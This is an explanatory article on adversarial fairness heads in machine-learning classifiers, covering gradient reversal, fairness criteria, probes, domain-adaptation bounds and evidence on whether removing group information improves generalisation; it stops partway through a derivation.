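# Adversarial fairness heads: does removing group information from a model's representation improve generalisation?

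## What a fairness head is and how it is trained

A fairness head is a small extra network that developers attach to a classifier during training. The head predicts a person's group, such as sex, race or age band, from the numbers the classifier computes internally, and training adjusts the rest of the classifier so that this prediction fails. Researchers have used the method since 2015, mostly to make automated decisions fairer. If a classifier's internal numbers have the same distribution in every group, its decisions cannot differ systematically between groups. Some researchers also expect such a classifier to generalise better to people outside its training data, while others expect it to generalise worse.

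In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to detect conditions such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They then froze each network and trained a new classifier on its internal representations to predict the patient's age, race and sex. The new classifier could predict all three, although the networks had learned only from disease labels. The result for race is surprising because clinicians know of no reliable sign of racial identity in such images. *Reading Race* (2021) noted this when it reported that AI models could predict self-reported race from the pixels alone.

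Newer models behave the same way. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined six large pretrained image models, four of which were trained only on natural images, not X-rays. A simple classifier on top of these models correctly ranked a random pair of one man and one woman about 94 times in 100, and a random pair of one Black and one White patient 83 times in 100.

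A disease classifier may use group information, such as race, as a shortcut, a correlation that helps prediction in the training data but does not hold where the model is used. An X-ray has no "race" column to delete. In tabular data, deleting the column is possible but not enough, as *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) illustrated with invented data. The model received a person's group and a noisy measurement that tended to be higher in one group. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of 0.7. Dropping the group would have left the measurement, which still carries group information. Adversarial training instead produced weights of 0.6 on the measurement and −0.6 on the group, so the model subtracted the part of the measurement that came from group membership.

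### Encoder, task head and fairness head

A neural network for classification has two parts, an encoder and a task head. The encoder, which is most of the network, turns an input X (an X-ray, a row of census data) into a representation Z, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. The task head, often a single layer, uses Z to predict the outcome Y. The fairness head is a third part that uses the same Z to predict the group A. Many papers call it the adversary. Developers can remove it after training because the classifier needs only the encoder and the task head.

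Write L_Y for the task loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions of the outcome, and L_A for the group loss, the same kind of penalty for wrong predictions of the group. Training then looks for a solution to

min (over encoder and task head) max (over fairness head) of L_Y − λ·L_A

The fairness head affects only the second term, which has a minus sign, so maximising over the fairness head means minimising the group loss L_A. This makes the head as good a group classifier as possible. The encoder affects both terms and is trained to lower the task loss while raising the group loss. The removal strength λ sets how much the group term counts. With λ = 0, the encoder learns exactly as it would in ordinary training, which minimises only the average prediction error (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM).

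If the encoder were trained on the group term alone, it could map every input to zero, which would leave the fairness head no information about group. *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* (Adel, Valera and colleagues, 2019) points out that the task head rules this out, because a constant representation is equally useless for predicting the outcome.

If the representation contains no group information, the head can do no better than output each group's share of the data. With the usual logarithmic penalty, its lowest possible loss is then the entropy of the group label, about 0.69 for two groups of equal size. Zhang and colleagues proved that if even the best possible head cannot get below this loss, its input is statistically independent of the group. The proof concerns the best possible head, and the one a developer has at the end of training may be much worse.

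### One training step

The most common way to train all three parts runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of examples, each with an input, an outcome and a group label.
2. The encoder computes a representation for each input. Both heads read it and output their predictions.
3. The program computes the two losses and their gradients. A gradient lists, for every parameter in the network, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.
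4. Each head takes a step against the gradient of its own loss. The task head improves at predicting the outcome and the fairness head at predicting the group.
5. The gradient of the group loss continues backwards towards the encoder. Where it leaves the fairness head, the program multiplies it by −λ.
6. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the gradient of the task loss and takes one step against the sum.

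The multiplication in step 5 is called gradient reversal. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) implemented it as a layer with no parameters that leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. Much of the method's popularity comes from this layer, because it lets standard training software run a min-max problem with a few lines of code. Implementations differ in what λ scales. In the 2014 version, λ scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder. In the updates given in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), λ also scales the fairness head's own step, so a small λ both slows the head's learning and weakens the gradient sent to the encoder.

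Other researchers alternate between updating the encoder and task head with the fairness head fixed, and updating the fairness head with the other two fixed. Both procedures are meant to reach the same saddle point, where neither side can improve by changing only its own parameters, and both tend to be unstable.

Not every training example needs a group label. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained the fairness head on a separate stream of examples. In most of their tests, 500 people with a known group, or 1.5% of the training data, were enough to change the fairness measures noticeably. The sample worked much better when it had equal numbers from each group.

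### A worked example, and why reversal may not be enough

Suppose an encoder has two parameters. On some batch, the gradient of the task loss is (0.4, 0.2) and the gradient of the group loss is (0.3, 0). The first parameter therefore affects both predictions, while the second affects only the prediction of the outcome. Let λ = 0.5.

A cooperative head is the same extra part, but its gradient reaches the encoder without the sign being flipped. This is ordinary multitask learning, where a network learns two tasks together because they may help each other. If the main task contributes a gradient of (0.4, 0.2) and the head contributes (0.15, 0), the encoder's gradient is (0.4 + 0.15, 0.2) = (0.55, 0.2). Gradient reversal subtracts the head's contribution instead, which gives (0.25, 0.2).

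Zhang and colleagues proposed an extra step before subtracting the group gradient, which is to remove the part of the task gradient that lies along the group gradient (its projection). Here that part is (0.4, 0), so removing it leaves (0, 0.2), and subtracting half of the group gradient then gives (−0.15, 0.2).

The effect of a small step on each loss is easy to work out. It is minus the step size times the dot product of the gradient that the encoder follows with that loss's own gradient. Per unit of step size:

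| Training rule | Gradient the encoder follows | Change in task loss | Change in group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0.4, 0.2) | −0.200 | −0.120 |
| Cooperative head | (0.55, 0.2) | −0.260 | −0.165 |
| Gradient reversal | (0.25, 0.2) | −0.140 | −0.075 |
| Reversal with projection | (−0.15, 0.2) | +0.020 | +0.045 |

Under gradient reversal, the group loss still falls whenever the task gradient has a large component in a direction that also reveals the group. The encoder then makes the group easier to predict, though less so than ordinary training would. Attaching a fairness head with a positive λ therefore does not by itself guarantee that any group information is removed. The projection prevents this because the remaining task gradient has no first-order effect on the group loss, and any further subtraction of the group-loss gradient can only raise that loss.

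In the last row the task loss also rises, so the protection makes the encoder worse at the task. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the encoder would follow (−0.06, 0.2), which would lower the task loss by 0.016 and raise the group loss by 0.018, as intended.

Plain reversal with λ = 1.83 would have given the same result, (−0.15, 0.2). In general, the projection amounts to gradient reversal with a removal strength that adjusts at every step, rising when the two gradients point the same way and falling when they conflict. A fixed λ may be too weak on one batch and too strong on the next.

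### Where the method came from, and what the head reads

Training a representation against a predictor predates its use for fairness. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 trained the components of a representation to be unpredictable from one another. They based their method directly on work by Ganin and colleagues on domain adaptation, which means using a classifier on data that differ from its training data. For example, a developer might want to classify book reviews but have labels only for film reviews. Ganin and colleagues attached a head that predicted which of the two collections an example came from, reversed the head's gradient, and called the result a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN).

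Edwards and Storkey replaced the collection with a person's sex or race. On the Adult dataset of census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions shrank roughly in proportion to the weight on the group term, until adding more weight had little effect. They also used the method to remove text from photographs of faces. Beutel and colleagues then used gradient reversal in a fairness model with two heads on one shared representation, and Adel and colleagues showed how to adapt an existing classifier by inserting one new layer beneath the two heads.

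In all of these systems, the head takes the representation as input. For the face photographs, the representation was the edited image. Zhang and colleagues instead gave their head only the task head's output. This requirement is weaker because the representation may contain any amount of group information as long as the final prediction does not reveal it.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) argues for giving the fairness head the representation, Z, as its input. A fairness head's score is the share of one group that it identifies correctly plus the share of the other, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If a task head that reads Z makes positive predictions for 25% of men and 8% of women, a fairness head could copy it, answering "man" for every positive prediction and "woman" for every negative one. It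 would be right about 25% of the men and 92% of the women and score 0.17, the difference between the two positive prediction rates. The best fairness head scores at least as well as this copy, so its score is an upper limit on the difference that any task head can produce from Z, including task heads that someone else trains later with no interest in fairness.

To test this on health insurance records, they trained an encoder with age as the group, froze it, and then trained plain classifiers on its output for ten new tasks, such as predicting whether a patient had claimed for a given condition. Their encoder gave the smallest difference in error rates between age groups on seven of the ten. An encoder whose adversary had seen only predictions did about as well as one trained with an ordinary fairness penalty. The head should therefore be attached to the representation when others will reuse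 that representation. The case for attaching it there is weaker for a single fixed task because, as Beutel and colleagues remark, removing group information from inside the model appears to be a stronger condition than equal outcomes and may reduce accuracy.

### Three fairness criteria in one table

"Fair" has several definitions in this literature, and a fairness head can make a model fairer by some of them and less fair by others. Zhang and colleagues predicted high income in the Adult data with and without their adversary. The counts below come from their test set, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

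| | Women, without | Men, without | Women, with | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, predicted high | 325 | 2,062 | 327 | 1,840 |
| High income, predicted low | 265 | 1,194 | 263 | 1,416 |
| Low income, predicted high | 120 | 697 | 313 | 533 |
| Low income, predicted low | 4,711 | 6,907 | 4,518 | 7,071 |
| Share predicted high | 8.2% | 25.4% | 11.8% | 21.9% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
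| False negative rate | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |
| Correct among those predicted high | 73.0% | 74.7% | 51.1% | 77.5% |

Demographic parity requires the model to make positive predictions at the same rate in every group. The rates are 8.2% and 25.4% without the adversary, and adding it narrows the gap to ten points.

Equalised odds requires the false positive rate (the share of low earners whom the model predicts to be high earners) and the false negative rate (the share of high earners whom it misses) to be equal across groups. Equality of opportunity is a weaker version that requires only one of the two rates to be equal. This model was trained to satisfy equalised odds and nearly did. Neither of the remaining differences between groups is statistically significant.

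Calibration by group requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a positive outcome, whatever their group. If the model gives a set of women and a set of men a 70% chance of high income, about 70% of each set should have a high income. For yes-or-no predictions, the nearest equivalent is the share of positive predictions that are correct in each group. These shares were almost equal at the start, but the adversary changed them to 51% and 78%.

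That last result follows from the difference in how common high incomes are in this test set (10.9% of women and 30.0% of men), not from a fault in the training. If the error rates are equal, false positives must make up a larger share of the positive predictions for women, because a smaller proportion of women have high incomes. Equalised odds and calibration therefore conflict whenever the outcome is more common in one group than in another and the model makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues saw the same conflict in models that recognise chest X-rays with no disease. The models with smaller differences in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration.

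Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which is 249 additional mistakes. Of these, 191 were about women, nearly all of them women on low incomes whom the model now predicted to be high earners.

The fairness criterion depends on the data the fairness head receives during training. If the head trains on everyone, the target is demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the target is equalised odds, because only group information beyond what the outcome already implies can improve its predictions. Beutel and colleagues obtained equality of opportunity by training the head only on people with one of the two outcomes. None of these set-ups targets calibration. From here on, a fairness gap means the difference between groups in one of the rates these criteria compare, and its size depends on which rate the researchers chose. In the X-ray work of Yang and colleagues, it is usually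 the false negative rate, because a missed disease is the error most likely to harm a patient.

### Probes and AUROC

Researchers use a probe to test whether a representation contains group information. They freeze the encoder, compute Z for people whose group they know, train a new classifier to predict A from Z, and test it on other people. A probe is like a fairness head, except that training it does not change the encoder. Because the probe learns from a fixed representation, while the fairness head is trained on one that changes at every step, the probe can succeed in predicting the group where the fairness head fails. The group information that a probe still recovers is called leakage. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) attributes leakage to weak adversaries, since a strong classifier may still be able to predict the group from the representation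 of an encoder trained against a weak one.

Most medical papers report a probe's success as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other. Suppose a probe for "over 70" gives two older patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two younger patients scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It orders three of the four older-younger pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can also measure how well the model predicts disease.

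Plain accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on the sizes of the groups. A probe of Madras and colleagues' adversarially trained encoder predicted the age group with 76.1% accuracy, only slightly better than the roughly 74% from always guessing the larger group.

A successful probe proves that the representation contains group information, but not that the task head uses it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Two features describe each object, and colour depends on one weighted combination of them and shape on another. A network that sorts by colour needs both features, so a probe can also read shape from its representation, even though the network does not use shape to decide colour.

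Kim and colleagues subtracted from each representation everything that a linear function of the patient's sex could account for, then retrained the disease classifiers. The average AUROC fell by less than 0.001, although sex was the attribute that probes recovered best. Removing race lowered it by 0.0015, and removing heart failure, which probes recovered less well than either, lowered it by 0.018. Disease AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, far more than the drop from removing race. The researchers removed only linear information and kept the encoders frozen, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an encoder would learn under adversarial training. It does show that the presence of group information, its use and the gap between groups need to be measured separately.

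### Three meanings of "generalises better"

A claim that fairness heads improve generalisation can refer to any of three results.

Better generalisation can mean higher accuracy on unseen data from the same source. For example, a hospital trains a model on some of its patients and tests it on the rest. The relation between group, input and outcome is the same in both sets, so a shortcut that worked in training also works in the test.

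It can mean higher accuracy in a shifted population, where that relation is different, such as another hospital, another country or a later decade. A shortcut may stop working there, and a model without it could be more accurate.

Better generalisation can also mean smaller fairness gaps in a shifted population. At a new hospital, a model may keep its overall accuracy while its errors concentrate in one group, or it may lose accuracy evenly across all groups. Yang and colleagues therefore report accuracy and fairness gaps separately. They found that accuracy at the hospital where a model was trained predicts accuracy elsewhere much more reliably than fairness there predicts fairness elsewhere.

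DANN was built to improve accuracy in a shifted population, and its head aligned labelled training examples with unlabelled ones from that population. A fairness head aligns groups within the training data, such as men with women or older patients with younger ones, and its training uses no data from the new population, such as patients at a new hospital. DANN's successes therefore do not necessarily carry over to fairness heads, even though Yang and colleagues and others use the name DANN for both. In the first fairness papers, Edwards and Storkey, Beutel and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Madras and colleagues all tested their models on held-out parts of the datasets they had trained on, and never on a shifted population. In those tests, fairness gaps usually shrank and accuracy usually fell a little.

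## The case that removing group information helps a model generalise

Researchers have offered three reasons why a fairness head might produce better generalisation than it did in those first tests. Constraining the representation may reduce overfitting when data are scarce. Removing group information may remove a shortcut that fails in a new population. A theorem from domain adaptation ties error in a new population to the difference between two sets of representations, and an adversary can reduce that difference. A further result shows that a fairness constraint can sometimes correct for biased training data.

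### Overfitting when data are few

A network overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Learning theory limits how large the damage can be. In a standard form, which Adel and colleagues use in their own proof, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for n training examples:

true error ≤ training error + R/2 + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best rule available to the model can match labels assigned by coin flips. If the model can fit noise, R is close to 1 and a low training error is little evidence that the model will do well on new data. A fairness head restricts the encoder to representations that hide the group. This leaves the model fewer rules to choose from, so R cannot rise and may fall. But the restriction can exclude good rules, which may raise the training error, and the model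 gains only if R falls by more than the training error rises. Both penalty terms usually shrink as n grows. At 95% confidence the last term is 0.055 for 500 examples and 0.004 for 100,000, so there is much less overfitting to prevent in a large dataset.

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, described how a model that predicts the rating in a customer review could learn to recognise individual authors by their style and repeat each author's usual rating. This works only for authors in the training data.

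The first experiment was on part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The tagger learned from general English web text and then from 600 review sentences by people whose sex and age were known, with one fairness head for each attribute. On held-out sentences from the same source, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.2% for women and from 91.1% to 92.1% for men. Average accuracy rose more, from 71.7% to 77.0%, on African-American Vernacular English from lyrics, subtitles and tweets, which the tagger had not seen in training. Each of these three sources gained at least four points.

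The second experiment, on predicting review ratings, produced no such gain. Li and colleagues used 10,000 reviews from each of five countries and added heads for sex, age and location. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, went from 40.1 to 40.2. But the heads clearly changed the representation. A classifier identified the reviewer's country from it 53.4% of the time after ordinary training and 28.1% of the time with all three heads, compared with 20% for guessing.

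Accuracy therefore rose only in the task for which the paper gives no measure of removal, and stayed flat in the task where removal is documented. Even an adversarial head whose accuracy has fallen to chance is weak evidence of removal, since Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that a newly trained classifier could still recover the group well above chance. Li and colleagues only speculate that the adversarial loss acted as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting. The amounts of data fit that explanation, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues also did not test the rating models on text from a new source.

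In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) ran one test with even fewer examples. They trained a network to name the person in a photograph, using 190 photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, while an adversary predicted the lighting. On 1,096 other photographs the network was right 89% of the time, against 85% for the best earlier method. Lighting has no relation to identity in these data, so the network can't use it as a shortcut, and any benefit from the adversary would have to come from better use of scarce examples. But the 85% came from a different method, and the paper gives no result for the same network without the adversary.

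In one experiment, a system translated French and German into English while an adversary tried to identify the source language from the system's representation. Adding the adversary raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 35.3 to 36.1 for French and from 27.6 to 28.1 for German.

Vuagniaux, Dia and colleagues more recently claimed higher accuracy in *Unified Adversarial Training for Bias Mitigation and Privacy Preservation*. Their network classified faces as male or female, while an adversary tried to identify the individual. With 500 training images, accuracy on new people rose from 64.1% to 67.7%. The abstract gives the improvement as about 6.7%, which does not match these figures. The results also overlap, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.7 points across runs. With much larger training sets, the networks all reached about 96% with or without the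 adversary. In a second task, estimating a person's pulse from video, the adversary lowered the test loss when the training data covered 10 to 50 people and raised it slightly when the data covered 79.

The regularisation argument predicts this, but it does not depend on the removed information being about sex, race or age. Vuagniaux and colleagues removed identity, and Xie and colleagues removed lighting and language.

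### Removing a shortcut

The shortcut argument does depend on which information the head removes. Suppose a model has two inputs, a real feature and the person's group. The feature agrees with the outcome for 80% of people everywhere. The group agrees with it for 90% of people in the training data but only 50% where the model is used. Both outcomes are equally common, and the feature and the group make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 people:

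| | Training data | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Feature and group both agree with the outcome | 720 | 400 |
| Only the group agrees | 180 | 100 |
| Only the feature agrees | 80 | 400 |
| Neither agrees | 20 | 100 |
| Correct predictions if the model follows the group | 900 | 500 |
| Correct predictions if the model follows the feature | 800 | 800 |

In the training data, the two inputs predict different outcomes for 260 people, and the group gives the correct prediction for 180 of them. The most accurate rule therefore always follows the group, and ordinary training will tend to find it. In the new population, that rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while a model that uses only the feature stays at 80%. Removing the group thus lowers accuracy by ten points on data like the training set and raises it by thirty in the new population. In general, removal improves accuracy if the group agrees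 with the outcome for less than 80% of people where the model is used, and reduces it if the group agrees for more.

A test on data from the same source as the training data would favour the model with the shortcut, scoring it at 90% and the other at 80%. If a developer used this test to choose the removal strength λ, the best value would misleadingly appear to be zero. In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) suggest choosing, among models that fit the training data, the one whose representation shares the least information with the unwanted attribute. In their experiments, which estimated that information directly instead of using an adversary, these models also generalised best to unbiased data. They add that in fairness applications a fairer representation does not necessarily generalise better.

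A fairness head may remove the real feature along with the group information. In the training data above, the feature matches the group for 740 of the 1,000 people (the 720 for whom both agree with the outcome and the 20 for whom neither does). A head given only the feature could therefore identify the group 74% of the time, so gradient reversal also pushes the encoder to discard the feature. If the head also receives the true outcome, the feature adds nothing to its prediction of the group, and this pressure disappears.

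In Xie and colleagues' theory, the encoder can hide an attribute and keep everything useful if the attribute has no relation to the outcome, as with lighting and identity. They call this a win-win equilibrium. If the two are related, as with age and savings, hiding the attribute makes the outcome harder to predict, and the removal strength sets the balance between these two goals. Their tests on census and credit records fit the second case, with overall accuracy similar to or lower than that of an unconstrained model. But accuracy rose for people who went against the usual pattern of group and outcome, from 74.8% to 78.8% in the census data. In the table, these are the 100 people in the training data whose group disagrees with their outcome. A model that follows the feature gets 80 of them right, compared with none for a model that follows the group.

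### Experiments with planted shortcuts

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) coloured a standard set of handwritten digits to create a shortcut. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training images (every zero was reddish, for example), so colour almost determined the digit. In the test images the colours were random, so they no longer helped to identify it.

Their head predicted the colour from the representation, and they trained the encoder against it in two ways. One was ordinary gradient reversal. The other trained the encoder to make the head's predictions as uncertain as possible, which is meant to lower the mutual information between colour and representation. Mutual information is how much seeing the representation reduces uncertainty about the colour, so it is zero when the representation contains no information about the colour.

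Kim and colleagues varied how closely the training colours clustered around each digit's typical colour. At every setting, their network classified the test digits better than an ordinarily trained network did. It also performed about as well as a network given only greyscale images, and slightly better in most settings. Greyscale conversion removes colour but keeps the shapes intact, so this comparison is good evidence that an adversary can remove a shortcut without destroying the real feature.

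The same method also improved accuracy on photographs. After training on bright dogs and dark cats, an ordinary network classified dark dogs and bright cats with 75.0% accuracy. Gradient reversal alone raised this to 83.6%, and the full method raised it to 90.3%. On an unselected mixture of pets, the corresponding accuracies were 92.5%, 94.6% and 96.4%.

Removing a human attribute gave smaller gains than removing digit colour. Kim and colleagues trained a network to classify sex from photographs of young women and older men. Removing age information raised its accuracy on older women and young men from 59.9% to 68.0%, and on a mixed test set from 84.4% to 86.7%. They suggest the gains were smaller because age and sex are not completely independent, whereas a digit's colour is unrelated to its shape. They conclude that developers need to understand a bias before removing it.

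Paul, Hadzic and colleagues (2020), in *TARA*, created a shortcut by leaving one subgroup out of the training data. For retinal photographs, for instance, they left out dark-skinned patients with diabetic retinopathy, so every dark-skinned patient in the training data had healthy eyes. The test sets contained equal numbers from every combination of group and outcome. Their adversarial head also received the true outcome.

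| Task and group | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with the head | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought mental health treatment (sex) | 63.2% | 82.2% | 20.7 → 4.6 points |
| Sought mental health treatment (age) | 68.4% | 80.8% | 21.7 → 1.3 points |
| Diabetic retinopathy (race) | 71.8% | 76.0% | 10.5 → 5.0 points |
| Age from face photographs (sex) | 69.1% | 73.3% | 21.7 → 14.0 points |
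| Age from face photographs (skin colour) | 74.4% | 76.5% | 13.9 → 9.6 points |

On the mental health survey, Paul and colleagues also tried adding random noise inside the network, which regularises it without using group information. With this noise, accuracy reached 67.8% in the test for sex and 75.0% in the test for age. Some of the gain may therefore come from regularisation, but most of the gain for sex does not.

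These are the largest improvements in the early work on human groups. The conditions favoured the method, because an entire subgroup was missing from training and the test set was balanced. The image results also depended heavily on the removal strength. Paul and colleagues tried 0.5 and 1.0 and reported whichever gave the higher accuracy, noting that accuracy could fall to about 60% at 1.0. A developer without labelled data from the new population would not know which value to choose.

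### The domain adaptation bound

Domain-adversarial networks have a theoretical justification that papers on fairness heads sometimes borrow. It concerns a source domain, where the developer has labelled training data, and a target domain, where the model will be used. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every rule h in a given class satisfies

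target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + J

The source error is how often h is wrong in the source domain, and the developer can estimate it from the labelled data.

D is the divergence between the domains and ranges from 0 to 1. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of the source examples and some share of the target examples, and D is the largest possible difference between those shares. The developer can estimate D without outcome labels by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and scoring it as Madras and colleagues scored their fairness head, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification. This score is closely related to D, and an encoder that lowers it makes D smaller.

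J, the best joint error, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve. If J is large, no rule works well in both domains, and training on the source cannot produce a good rule for the target. Measuring J requires outcome labels from the target domain, which the developer usually lacks.

The proof compares h with this best joint rule. In the target domain, h's error rate is at most the best joint rule's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

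The full theorem adds a term because the developer estimates D from a finite sample. For a linear rule on nine features and 10,000 unlabelled examples from each domain, that term is about 0.57 at 95% confidence. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a term this large makes the bound more useful as a guide to which factors matter than as a numerical guarantee.

The example with the 80% feature shows both the appeal and the weakness of the bound. In it, the training data are the source and the place where the model is used is the target. The next table gives every term of the bound except the sampling term for three possible representations, along with the score of a fairness head given the same representation.

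| Representation contains | Source error | D | J | Bound on target error | Actual target error | Fairness head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and group | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Group only | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Feature only | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Keeping only the feature gives the lowest bound and the lowest actual error, which is consistent with the argument for alignment. But D is also zero if the encoder keeps only the group, because each group makes up half of both domains. An adversary that compares domains, like the one in DANN, therefore cannot distinguish the two representations, and the task loss is lower for the group because its source error is lower. The group has the higher bound because its J is higher, but neither the adversary nor the task loss can measure J. The fairness head's score differs between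 the two representations, so in this example a fairness head would push the encoder in a more useful direction than the domain adversary for which the theory was developed. The theorem does not explain this advantage, because it contains no term for how well a head predicts the group.

Alignment can also make J worse. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single number as input. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the outcome is positive above −0.5. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the outcome is positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" makes no mistakes in either domain, so J is 0. An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input aligns the domains perfectly, with both spread evenly between 0 and 1. But positive source cases now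 lie above 0.5 and positive target cases below it. Any prediction at any point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a rule that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target case, and J rises to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that alignment must cause errors whenever the outcome is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose 30% of source patients and 10% of target patients have a disease. With a perfectly aligned representation, any task head makes positive predictions at the same rate in both domains. If it makes no errors on the source, it labels 30% of target patients as ill and is wrong about at least 20% of all target patients. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which combine invariance with low source error are "fundamentally flawed" in such cases. The same arithmetic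 applies to groups within one population and is the basis of the case against removing group information.

### What a bound for groups can promise

The theorem applies to a fairness head if groups take the place of domains. With men as the source and women as the target, it limits how far the error for women can exceed the error for men, and the head is meant to reduce D. This limit applies to fairness gaps in a population like the training data, not to error at a new hospital.

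Adel and colleagues proved a generalisation bound specifically for fairness heads. It uses the same measure of distance between two groups, and holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

distance in the population ≤ distance in the training sample + (R₀ + R₁)/2 + 2√(log(1/δ) / n)

R₀ and R₁ are the Rademacher complexities for the two groups. If the head has brought the groups close together in a large sample, and the model is not too flexible, the groups are also close in the population. The COMPAS training set, which covers criminal defendants, had about 3,170 records, so the last term is 0.06 at 95% confidence.

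The bound therefore shows that invariance can carry over to new people from the same source. It contains no term for error on the main task, so it cannot show that predictions become more accurate. Adel and colleagues argue that training the task head reduces the complexity terms, but these depend on the sample and on all the rules the model could have learned, so lowering the error of one rule does not change them. In their held-out tests, the adversarial head reduced accuracy from 89.3% to 88.4% at predicting reoffending and from 90.1% to 88.6% at predicting income. A variant that used more diverse training batches lost slightly less accuracy.

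### When the training data are biased

Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide if the data misrepresent one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a model of biased data in which positive examples from a disadvantaged group are sometimes missing or mislabelled as negative by human labellers.

Suppose the best possible rule predicts a positive outcome for 900 of the group's 1,800 members and is wrong a third of the time. Of those 900 people, 600 are truly positive and 300 are negative. If only one in three of the group's positives is included in the training data, the data contains 200 positives and 300 negatives from these 900 people. A model trained in the ordinary way then predicts a negative outcome for the whole group. Its true accuracy for the group is 50%, compared with 67% for the best rule.

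Equality of opportunity, applied here to the false negative rate, can prevent this. A model that predicted "negative" for everyone in the disadvantaged group would have to do the same in the other group, where the data are sound and the mistakes would be costly. For missing positives, Blum and Stangl proved that the most accurate rule satisfying this constraint on the biased data is the best rule for the true population whenever

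(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

Here r is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, η is the error rate of the best rule, and β is the share of the group's positives that remain in the data. In the example above, if the group makes up a quarter of the population, the left side is 0.22 and the constraint recovers the best rule. A longer version, which covers missing examples and wrong labels together, holds for any amount of such bias if the group is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

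The proof also assumes that positive outcomes are equally common in both groups, that the best rule has the same error rate in each and makes its errors evenly, and that data are unlimited. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other data distributions and model classes, provided the best classifier is fair and robust.

The choice of constraint also matters. Equalised odds corrects for missing positives but fails when labellers have marked positives as negative. Demographic parity fails even when the best rule makes no mistakes. If half of each group is truly positive and half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing, the best rule labels only a third of that group's remaining members as positive. Raising that rate to one half to match the other group makes the model label some truly negative people as positive. A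 fairness head that trains on everyone targets demographic parity, so the theorem does not support that design. The theorem's constraint is closer to that of a head trained only on people with positive outcomes. Even then, Blum and Stangl constrained the predictions and let the model use a separate rule for each group, which a representation without group information might not allow.

The improvement would not show up on held-out data with the same bias. In the example, the rule that rejects the whole disadvantaged group would score 75% on that group's biased records, while the best rule would score only 67%.

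## The case that removing group information can only cost accuracy on familiar data

The opposing case concerns test data from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut still works and removing it discards useful information. The simplest version of the argument requires no assumptions about the network. A task head with the full input could do anything that a task head with the representation can do, because it could compute the representation first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best predictions from the full input are therefore at least as good as the best from any representation.

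Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, write this as an inequality:

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | Z) ≤ H(Y)

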